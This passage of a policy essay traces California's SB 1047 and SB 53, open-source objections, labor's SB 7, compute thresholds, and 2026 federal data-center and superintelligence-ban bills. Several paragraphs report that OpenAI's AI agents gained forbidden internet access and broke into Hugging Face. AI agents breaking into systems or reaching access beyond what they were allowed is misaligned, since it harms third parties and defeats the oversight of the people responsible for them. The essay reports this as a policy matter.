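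"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue a developer whose violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million could therefore owe up to $10 million for a first violation, however small the actual loss, which is a much stronger reason to be careful than the prospect of taking up a few volunteers' time at RubyGems.

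Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if the legislature later funded it.

### Why publishers of open weights objected

Developers of open models first objected to the shutdown rule, because they can't switch off copies other people have downloaded. In June the Assembly committee limited the rule to models the developer controls, and wrote that the open source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The kill switch remained a popular argument against the bill long after this change.

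Responsibility for modified copies was a harder problem. The June text held the original developer responsible for a model until somebody else had retrained it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for GPT-4's training, while OpenAI said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore start to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much text as its original training used. OpenAI can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer, but Meta can't stop someone who has downloaded Llama from fine-tuning it.

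On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter that praised CalCompute and asked for changes to much of the rest of the bill. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" of safety that developers had to give. They also found the bill's definition of an open source model too narrow, because many developers publish models with legal or technical restrictions. They suggested working with the Open Source Initiative on a broader definition. Two months later, the Initiative published a definition that excluded models with such restrictions.

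### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill a week after the letter. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Several of them answered the open source objections directly:

| Objection | Amendment |
|---|---|
| Nobody can give "reasonable assurance" about a model's future uses | Developers owe "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American injury law |
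| People who adapt an open model could become liable as its developers | Nobody who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning counts as a developer |
| A publisher could be blamed for whatever a criminal does | The publisher is liable only if its model "materially enabled" the harm |
| A new agency would have too much power | The planned Frontier Model Division disappears, and a nine-member board includes someone from the open source community |

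Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. The final text no longer defined open source AI, so the complaint that the definition was too narrow no longer applied.

These changes address the ransom note example well. A word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write one, so its maker would not have "materially enabled" the crime. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

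Mozilla (2024) still asked for a veto, complaining that the new board would oversee the computing thresholds without any legal requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". This was a weak objection to the final text, which required a state agency to revise the thresholds every year from 2027, with advice from the open source community. The agency would not have been required to raise them, but neither it nor the board could have changed the $100 million minimum. A startup or university that spent less than that on training a new model would have been exempt whatever the board decided.

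Small developers had an indirect reason to worry, because most of them build on models that large companies give away. Brooks (2024) made this argument for Stability AI, which publishes image models, in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. A commenter on the Lemmy thread *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* also made it, in reply to someone who had pointed out that the bill covered only huge companies. If Meta stopped publishing its weights to avoid liability, researchers and volunteers who had no obligations under the bill would lose out.

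Whether Meta would have stopped depends on what its next model could do. If tests showed that even a modified copy was little help to someone building a weapon, Meta could publish it and keep the test results. If a modified copy was a great deal of help, the release would probably have been illegal, since no safeguard survives in the hands of someone determined to remove it. (The final text was oddly drafted here. Read literally, its list of derivative models leaves out copies that someone fine-tunes for less than $10 million, which is how nearly everyone would do it. But the developer still had to assess the risk of such changes before release.)

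No amendment could have resolved that last case, because the bill's supporters wanted to stop exactly those releases. The EU had drawn a similar line by denying its open source exemptions to models with systemic risk. Anyone who thinks people should always be free to run and change a model has to either oppose any such line or argue that no model will ever be that dangerous.

### Unions and actors accept catastrophic risk

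The Assembly committee's June 2024 list of supporters consists mostly of AI safety groups and small technology companies. It also includes the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. EFF registered its position as "support if amended".

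SAG-AFTRA joined the bill's supporters in September, though SB 1047 would have added nothing to the rules on digital replicas that the union had won in its 2023 contract. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), the union's letter to Newsom began with harms its members had already suffered, deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It then discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called the bill "a measured first step". The National Organization for Women wrote that the kinds of disasters experts feared would hit vulnerable groups hardest. Its president told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

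More than 125 people in entertainment signed another letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The signers attacked "the billionaire opponents of SB 1047" for dismissing grave threats as fantasy and asked Newsom to look out for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

The 2023 reply to the pause letter had treated talk of catastrophe as the companies' own propaganda, whereas the actors accused the companies of playing catastrophe down. The actors' version fit the facts of 2024 better, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had written letters against a bill that addressed catastrophic risk. The unions' letters don't show that ordinary SEIU or SAG-AFTRA members worried about biological weapons, because leaders wrote them, possibly at the request of allies. But anti-corporate views plainly didn't require the actors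 or the unions to reject the risk.

SB 1047 drew an odd mix of supporters. Elon Musk backed it, and Anthropic wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" after Wiener made changes the company had asked for. A critic of corporate power could reasonably ask why a safety law needed amendments from one of the few companies it would cover.

### Mozilla and the Chamber of Commerce use the same words

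Most registered opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA. The list also included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which have no obvious connection to frontier models. Opponents outside that list included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Democratic members of Congress such as Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren.

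Many of them said they were defending small developers against large ones:

- Mozilla feared that AI was ending up "in the hands of a few large, tech companies".
- The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, predicted less open development and more "reliance on proprietary systems".
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worried about small businesses that use open models "to compete against their larger counterparts".
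- The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, told the Assembly committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players".

An organization's requests are more informative than its wording, which doesn't reveal whether an objection is anti-corporate or commercial. Mozilla and its partners called themselves strong proponents of effective AI regulation and listed clauses they wanted Wiener to fix. By contrast, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators a week after the amendments that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could save the bill. CalChamber preferred a national approach, but Congress was not about to pass such a law, so for the time being that meant the voluntary promises companies had made to the White House.

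Financial interest also helps distinguish the groups, though imperfectly. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that gives its models away. Andreessen Horowitz told Newsom in its letter that it was a leading investor in open source AI developers, so it would profit from the freedom it was defending. Hugging Face, which signed with Mozilla, is a company whose business depends on people publishing models. Meta had a real interest in open weights as well as in avoiding lawsuits. These commercial motives don't make the argument about small developers false.

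Some Lemmy users judged the bill by who opposed it. If Google, Amazon and OpenAI were lobbying against it, one asked, did anyone "genuinely think they were acting against their own collective self-interests"? Another concluded that Mozilla was helping giant corporations avoid responsibility. The companies' lobbying is good evidence that the bill would have burdened them, and it refutes the theory that they secretly wanted the bill to keep competitors out. But it doesn't show that the bill was harmless to open models, because a rule that is only a nuisance to Google can still do severe harm to people who depend on Meta's free weights.

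The business lobby also borrowed the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. CalChamber (2024) publicized a letter in which Lofgren complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. AI ethics researchers had made the same criticism of the pause letter. Lofgren may well have been sincere, but the Chamber's position on another bill a year later showed that its concern about lost jobs had not lasted.

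### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give people "a false sense of security". He added that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, while ignoring whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

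Newsom never mentions open source in his veto message. Mozilla, Meta and the Chamber of Commerce had all invoked it in the preceding months, but he gave a different reason in public. The open source campaign may still have influenced him, since it helped make opposition respectable among Democrats. Democrats on the House science committee, for example, cited an earlier Mozilla statement on openness in their letter against the bill.

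His two complaints also imply different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more developers, including some of the startups and open projects that opponents wanted to protect. But it should cover less if the bill was too strict about harmless uses.

### What became law in 2025

Newsom asked a group of AI experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, based on their report. In July 2025, Wiener presented the bill as a disclosure law for the largest companies in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September.

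| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of care | Must be published and followed |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Shutdown and outside audits | Required | Not required |
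| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30% of the computing cost of training | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same 10^26 threshold he had criticized in SB 1047. His decision is defensible, because covering the wrong model does less damage when the developer only has to publish information. But it suggests that he had objected to the duties in SB 1047 at least as much as to its criteria for covering models.

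Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says industry lobbying weakened SB 53. The law's whistleblower protections are also narrower than those in SB 1047, which would have protected a developer's employees generally, as well as contractors who worked on the risks. SB 53's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious dangers, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

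Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed both bills and changed its mind only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. Under SB 1047, the test was instead whether an incident had raised the risk of a critical harm, and one example in the bill was a model that acts without a user's request. OpenAI's staff had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If the models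 were large enough to be covered, that discovery might have started a 72-hour reporting period more than a month before the break-in. But the report would have gone to the attorney general, who would have had no duty to warn Hugging Face.

Open source groups don't seem to have campaigned against SB 53 as they had against SB 1047. They had much less reason to, since the law doesn't forbid any release or hold publishers liable for what others do with their weights. They turned instead to a separate law on labeling AI-generated media, which requires some developers to revoke a user's license if the user removes the labeling feature. Legislators had again assumed that developers can take back what they have released, but open source licenses are normally permanent, so GitHub joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for an amendment.

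### Labor's own bill fails

In 2025 California's unions put more effort into SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, than into SB 53. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the California Labor Federation sponsored it. Employers would have had to tell workers when they used software to make decisions about hiring, pay or discipline, and could not have fired or disciplined anyone based only on the software's output. A person would at least have had to look into the case before an employer could fire someone like Doctorow's radiologist over a machine's rating.

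The Chamber of Commerce, which had relayed Lofgren's concern about lost jobs, opposed SB 7. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He found SB 7's notice rules too broad, since they applied even to harmless tools.

The governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, but vetoed SB 7, which addressed present harm to workers. The legislature had passed both bills, so a shortage of attention doesn't explain the outcome very well, though people who think that concern about extinction crowds out everyday problems could cite it. SB 7 would have affected employers across the state, from warehouses to hospitals, while SB 53's duties are light and fall mostly on a handful of AI companies. Governors find it easier to sign a law when few businesses have to change anything. SAG-AFTRA and SEIU had supported SB 1047 a year earlier, but this did not protect labor's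 own bill.

### Frontier models below the threshold

The 10^26 threshold now excludes models it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If so, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a company, but the law's disclosure requirements for each new frontier model don't cover the smaller ones.

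Newsom's warning about smaller models has therefore held up, though he expected specialized models and these are general. Computing power was a reasonable proxy for capability in 2024, when developers improved models mostly by making them bigger. It becomes a worse proxy as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring the state to update the computing threshold every year, but its $100 million minimum training cost would have limited the effect of those updates. As computing gets cheaper, a model can become more dangerous while the cost of training it falls below the minimum, and the Assembly committee had warned that only the legislature could then fix the problem. The minimum would also have exempted small developers. Legislators who lower both thresholds to keep up with efficient models will eventually regulate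 the universities and nonprofits that Mozilla said it was worried about.

Other measures have their own defects. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text before post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this "directionally much better than just compute". But Kaplan points out that perplexity ignores the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is closer to what Newsom wanted, but a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so tests can't determine who must write a safety plan before training.

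Lawmakers could also regulate by company instead of by model, as SB 53 partly does with its $500 million revenue test. This suits people who blame large companies for the harms of AI, and it leaves volunteers alone. It is less suited to preventing catastrophe, because a small company could publish an efficient but dangerous model and still fall below the revenue threshold.

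## Data centers and superintelligence: the coalition of 2026

Unions, actors and people who fear catastrophe had all supported SB 1047. In 2026 campaigners tried to build a similar alliance nationally and to add people who fight data centers near their homes. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills for this alliance. The first, in March, would stop construction of AI data centers, and the second, in September, would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. By then he was appearing at the same event as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser.

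### Two protests

On February 28, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group, held a joint march in Britain. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, left unhappy. Understanding AI quotes him as calling most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He didn't object to allying with people he deeply disagreed with, but he didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him.

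That is one man's impression, and a Pull the Plug supporter may have found the extinction speeches just as annoying. But people at a march do lend their presence to whatever the speakers say, whereas the Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic's red lines knew exactly which two sentences they were endorsing.

Three weeks later, Michaël Trazzi held a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. He asked only that each AI company agree to pause if all the others did, and he left out how a pause would work because people would have argued about it. About 200 people came, up from about 25 at earlier protests, which made it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Trazzi wasn't trying for a large crowd because he mainly wanted to reach Anthropic's employees.

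Speakers there were pleased to have Sanders on their side, but their movement and his had been opposing each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary that March, a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was running for Congress against Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

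### What local opponents have won

Far more people turn up to oppose data centers. In September 2025, hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where a developer wanted to build a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. The township has about 8,000 people, and its planning meetings normally draw an audience of three. More than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting lasted until after 2 am. The township suspended data center development for six months, and the developer withdrew. One organizer described his allies as ranging from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers".

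In 2025, developers canceled more than 25 American data center projects worth over $50 billion after local opposition, according to the news site Heatmap. They canceled about 40% of the projects that met such opposition. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

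These victories don't necessarily reduce the number of data centers. After a developer gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed another a hundred miles north. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that the new site covered 1,800 acres, fifteen times the area of the old one. Residents who have protected their own town may also have no further interest in AI. Factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no opposition, which suggests that many people object to the data centers themselves rather than the industry.

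### Whether data centers use much water

Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and Heatmap found that press accounts cite it more often than any other reason for local opposition. Understanding AI considers the problem greatly exaggerated, as do some of the AI safety campaigners who want to work with these residents.

The national figures support the campaigners. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers of all kinds consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, mostly for cooling. The power plants that supplied them consumed another 211 billion gallons, though that estimate includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. American golf courses used roughly 550 billion gallons in 2020, according to the golf industry's own survey. Companies have built many more data centers since 2023, but on-site use could grow to ten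 times that year's level and still be less than a third of golf's.

Data centers can use a large share of a small town's water even if their national total is small. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Both sides can therefore be right, because one is describing national use and the other the effect on a particular river or aquifer. An operator can save water by cooling with refrigeration instead of evaporation, but this takes more electricity, and residents complain about their electricity bills too.

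### A freeze with something for each group

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on March 25. It would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions.

The draft opens with findings about the danger, nearly all of them quotations from rich people. Six of the ten entries in the first list are about jobs. The draft gives the net worth of five of the men it names, starting with Elon Musk's $826.6 billion. It quotes Larry Ellison's prediction that constant recording will keep citizens on "their best behavior", and mentions a Mark Zuckerberg data center that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Only one entry gives a probability of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. A second list names people who have asked for regulation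 or a pause. It quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, and a later call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

This is close to what Lee Vinsel called criti-hype. One finding is a forecast by the head of Microsoft AI that software will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Microsoft sells that software, so its forecast is poor evidence. Sanders could reply that he only needs to show what the companies are aiming for. That would be a good reply about Jeff Bezos's reported plan to replace 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, because Amazon can decide whether to carry it out, but not about predictions for the whole economy.

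The conditions for ending the freeze read like a list of everyone the sponsors hoped to recruit.

| Condition | Who benefits most |
|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release, to protect health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" | People who fear catastrophe, civil liberties and child safety groups |
| Policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of the companies' wealth for the public | Unions and the left |
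| No increase in consumers' electricity bills | Households |
| No worsening of climate change or harm to the environment | Environmental groups |
| A right for affected communities to approve or reject a data center | Local opponents |
| No government subsidies | Taxpayers |
| Union jobs at prevailing wages, with apprenticeships | Construction unions |

The freeze would end only if Congress met every condition and explicitly ended it by law. Requiring every condition helps hold a coalition together, because a group that has won its own demand still has to wait for the others. The conditions would also make the freeze nearly permanent if taken literally, because no large building is harmless to the environment and no government knows how to prevent all job losses from a technology. But a later Congress could repeal the whole law, so in practice the conditions would bind nobody and are better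 understood as a joint list of demands.

Ocasio-Cortez's statement also appealed to several groups at once. She mentioned surveillance by the immigration agency ICE, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, then spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Both people who fear extinction and those who are only worried about democracy can agree with that phrase.

The groups would not gain equally. Residents would get what they want immediately. Construction workers would lose work at first in return for better terms later. People who fear catastrophe would gain less than they might expect, because companies could keep training models in existing data centers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need new data centers, and developers keep finding ways to make better models with the same computing power.

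To address the objection that companies would simply build abroad, the bill would also forbid the export of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, this provision would require a country to have its own rules on job losses, electricity bills and union labor, so at first the United States could export this hardware to almost no other country. China, however, could still use the chips it makes itself.

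The draft would not exempt public or nonprofit data centers. A site counts if its operator uses it for AI "at scale", which the draft doesn't define, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or very power-hungry racks. A public cluster like the one California planned for researchers would have to wait along with Meta's. Free software supporters who want fully open models need such clusters to train them.

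Still, two of the bill's provisions would be useful without the freeze. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly figures for each AI data center's water use, emissions, noise, wages and permanent jobs, and could inspect sites to check them. These figures would replace much of the guesswork about water.

The bill had almost no chance of passing, and one professional forecaster put the probability at "less than zero". But the idea spread. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that the Republican candidates for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, and the Democratic candidate for governor in Ohio, backed some kind of pause on construction. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

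### From data centers to superintelligence

On September 3 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors were responding to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle.

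Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that the ban covers two kinds of system: those that beat people in most domains or tasks, and those able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately. It could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Developers would submit plans before starting and get approval before releasing anything, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

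Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and also describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The threshold for the pause is a tenth of the one in SB 1047 and the same as the EU's for presuming systemic risk, so it could cover some of the efficient Claude models that fall below California's limit. The definition of superintelligence is much less precise. The department would have to choose whether it means a system that beats an average person at most tasks or one that beats the best expert at each. The first is much easier to build and could be built years earlier.

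The sponsors' summary contains nothing about wages, layoffs, electricity bills or a town's right to refuse a data center. In March each group had its own condition, but in September they all had to support the same demand. In June, Sanders had put the economic part into a separate bill, which would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund.

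People who fear catastrophe welcomed the bill, though not all of them endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, had objected on September 3 that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and cheaper goods. When Casar introduced the bill, he stressed that it would not pause all AI and said he too looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

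Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control, and none embraced it. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that the congresswoman led the data center bill in the House, but declined to comment on halting the technology. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The September bill proposes a licensing agency as the next step, but leaves nearly all the agency's rules to be written later.

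### Labor's doubts about extinction

Brian Merchant had warned in the spring that Sanders's talk of human survival was alienating some people on the labor left. Those who think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving would have to accept the companies' account to support an emergency ban, whereas they could support the March bill for the sake of wages and ignore its findings.

Casar responded with an economic argument. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes an interview in which he urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and to side with working people who expect AI to turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires". The two arguments fit together reasonably well, because few governments could control a company powerful enough to replace most workers. But a worker who doubts that companies can build superintelligence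 has no reason to accept either argument.

Union leaders evidently saw some use in the alliance. In September, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, organized by the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter. Their attendance doesn't show that their members had come to believe AI could cause human extinction, and neither does SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047.

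### Jacob Coxon and the suspicion of a cartel

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which turned a policy argument into a national scare. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-leaning American Prospect, describes what followed. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction above 10%. Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, given "everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

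Wimbish and Dayen distrusted all of this. They called the mood "mass panic" and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Amodei had proposed allowing the biggest companies to coordinate their pace, and the companies were reportedly already setting up a body to write their own standards. Wimbish and Dayen thought this looked like a cartel. They also took Amodei's statement that the government and the public should have "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

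This suspicion is more specific than the usual one, which is that warnings of doom are advertising. A company that loses money on every new model would benefit if all its rivals slowed down together, but it could not arrange this alone. If the theory is right, the companies should want a voluntary agreement that they run themselves, with an antitrust exemption, and dislike an agency that can refuse them a charter. Amodei's proposal fits that prediction, but it would also be a natural first step for someone who was simply afraid.

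Sanders and Casar largely agreed with the Prospect about voluntary promises. Sanders said a few Big Tech chief executives couldn't be allowed to "write their own rules", and Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits according to their own appetite for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". It would be odd to accuse the two of working for a cartel when they want to threaten its members with prison.

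A mandatory pause could still help the leading companies. If they could keep selling their existing models, they would save the cost of training new ones, while a newcomer could not legally catch up. The charters might have a similar effect, since OpenAI can afford more lawyers than a startup. The tax in Sanders's June bill would offset some of that advantage.

The Prospect's alternative was to use existing laws. Breaking into computers is a crime, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. The commission might treat a broken public promise to pause as deception if the promise was definite enough. But these laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, and intent is hard to prove when the intruder is a model. No general American law requires a company to show that a model is safe before training it. People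 who take Coxon's warning seriously will see this as a large gap, while those who think he is mistaken may consider enforcing existing laws enough.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

The Pro-Human Assembly took place in Washington on September 15. Besides Sanders, Casar and the union leaders, the speakers included Steve Bannon, the Republican legislators Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, and Amy Kremer, whose earlier organization held the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, introduced Sanders and Bannon one after the other.

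The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) condemns the program but gives the fullest account of it. The assembly launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organizations, which planned to lobby state legislatures when they met in January. The assembly also launched a campaign to "freeze AI", with a national walkout on October 20. Kremer's new group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop bus tour called Data Center Revolt.

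The site, which belongs to a Trotskyist party, objects that Sanders and the unions are making fascists respectable. In its view, workers were growing angry at Trump and at both parties, and the assembly would lead that anger somewhere harmless. It adds that the Future of Life Institute takes money from the very billionaires its speakers attack. Musk gave the institute $10 million when it started, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin later gave it some $665 million. The article also brings up the institute's 2022 offer of $100,000 to a foundation linked to a far-right Swedish outlet. (The institute withdrew that offer after looking into the outlet and paid nothing.)

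The organizers described the event as a way to bring "different political perspectives" together, which is essentially their defense of it. Republicans controlled Congress, so no bill could pass without Republican votes. Bannon had also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez quoted in their March bill, so the alliance was not entirely new. Environmentalists and conservative farmers have often opposed the same pipeline while agreeing on little else.

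That defense works best for a single vote on a single bill. Members of a coalition with a name, a platform and a shared stage have to agree on more. Ocasio-Cortez had listed surveillance by ICE among the harms of AI, while Blackburn has promised to deport immigrants by "planes, trains or starships". Both could vote to halt superintelligence, but they could hardly campaign together against using AI to find people to deport, which is one of the harms anti-corporate critics care about most. The article's case is stronger on this point than in its claim that the alliance exists to calm workers down, for which the speaker list is no evidence.

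In practice the walkout looked like a left-wing project. The campaign group Irreplaceable listed 22 partners on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, among them the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, Stop the AI Race and a group called Schools Drop ICE. Kremer's Humans First was not on the list, and neither was the AFL-CIO, though National Nurses United was. Many American union contracts prohibit strikes during their term, which may be one reason a federation would rather speak at a conference than sponsor a Tuesday walkout. The list doesn't show how many people walked out.

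Some groups did take up one another's arguments. Food & Water Watch, an environmental organization known for campaigns about water and pollution, published a petition, *Congress*, asking people to support the Sanders–Casar bill. The petition begins with scientists who see a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and it doesn't mention water. This is real frame bridging, though petition writers choose whatever arguments they expect to attract signatures, and Coxon had just put extinction in the news.

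### Free software and a ban on superintelligence

None of the walkout's 22 partners is a free software foundation or a group that, like EFF, works mainly on digital rights. Their absence from the list doesn't show that they refused, and the wider coalition had more than twice as many members. But the earlier positions of free software and digital rights groups suggest different answers.

The Open Source Initiative had called that year for more open American models at the frontier, which a pause on everything above 10^25 operations would prevent. Mozilla had opposed SB 1047, a milder bill, because it feared the bill would concentrate AI in a few companies. SourceHut and postmarketOS would lose little from a pause, since they already refuse generated code and object to the industry's energy use. Codeberg might even benefit from the March bill, because halting data center construction would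 reduce demand for the drives it buys, which AI had made much more expensive.

The threshold matters a great deal to developers of fully open models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Apertus, the Swiss model that Ben Werdmuller praised, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the limit, so an American university could train an equivalent model during the pause. A model with twice the weights, trained on the same amount of text, would exceed the limit, and the university would have to wait for the department and then apply for a charter.

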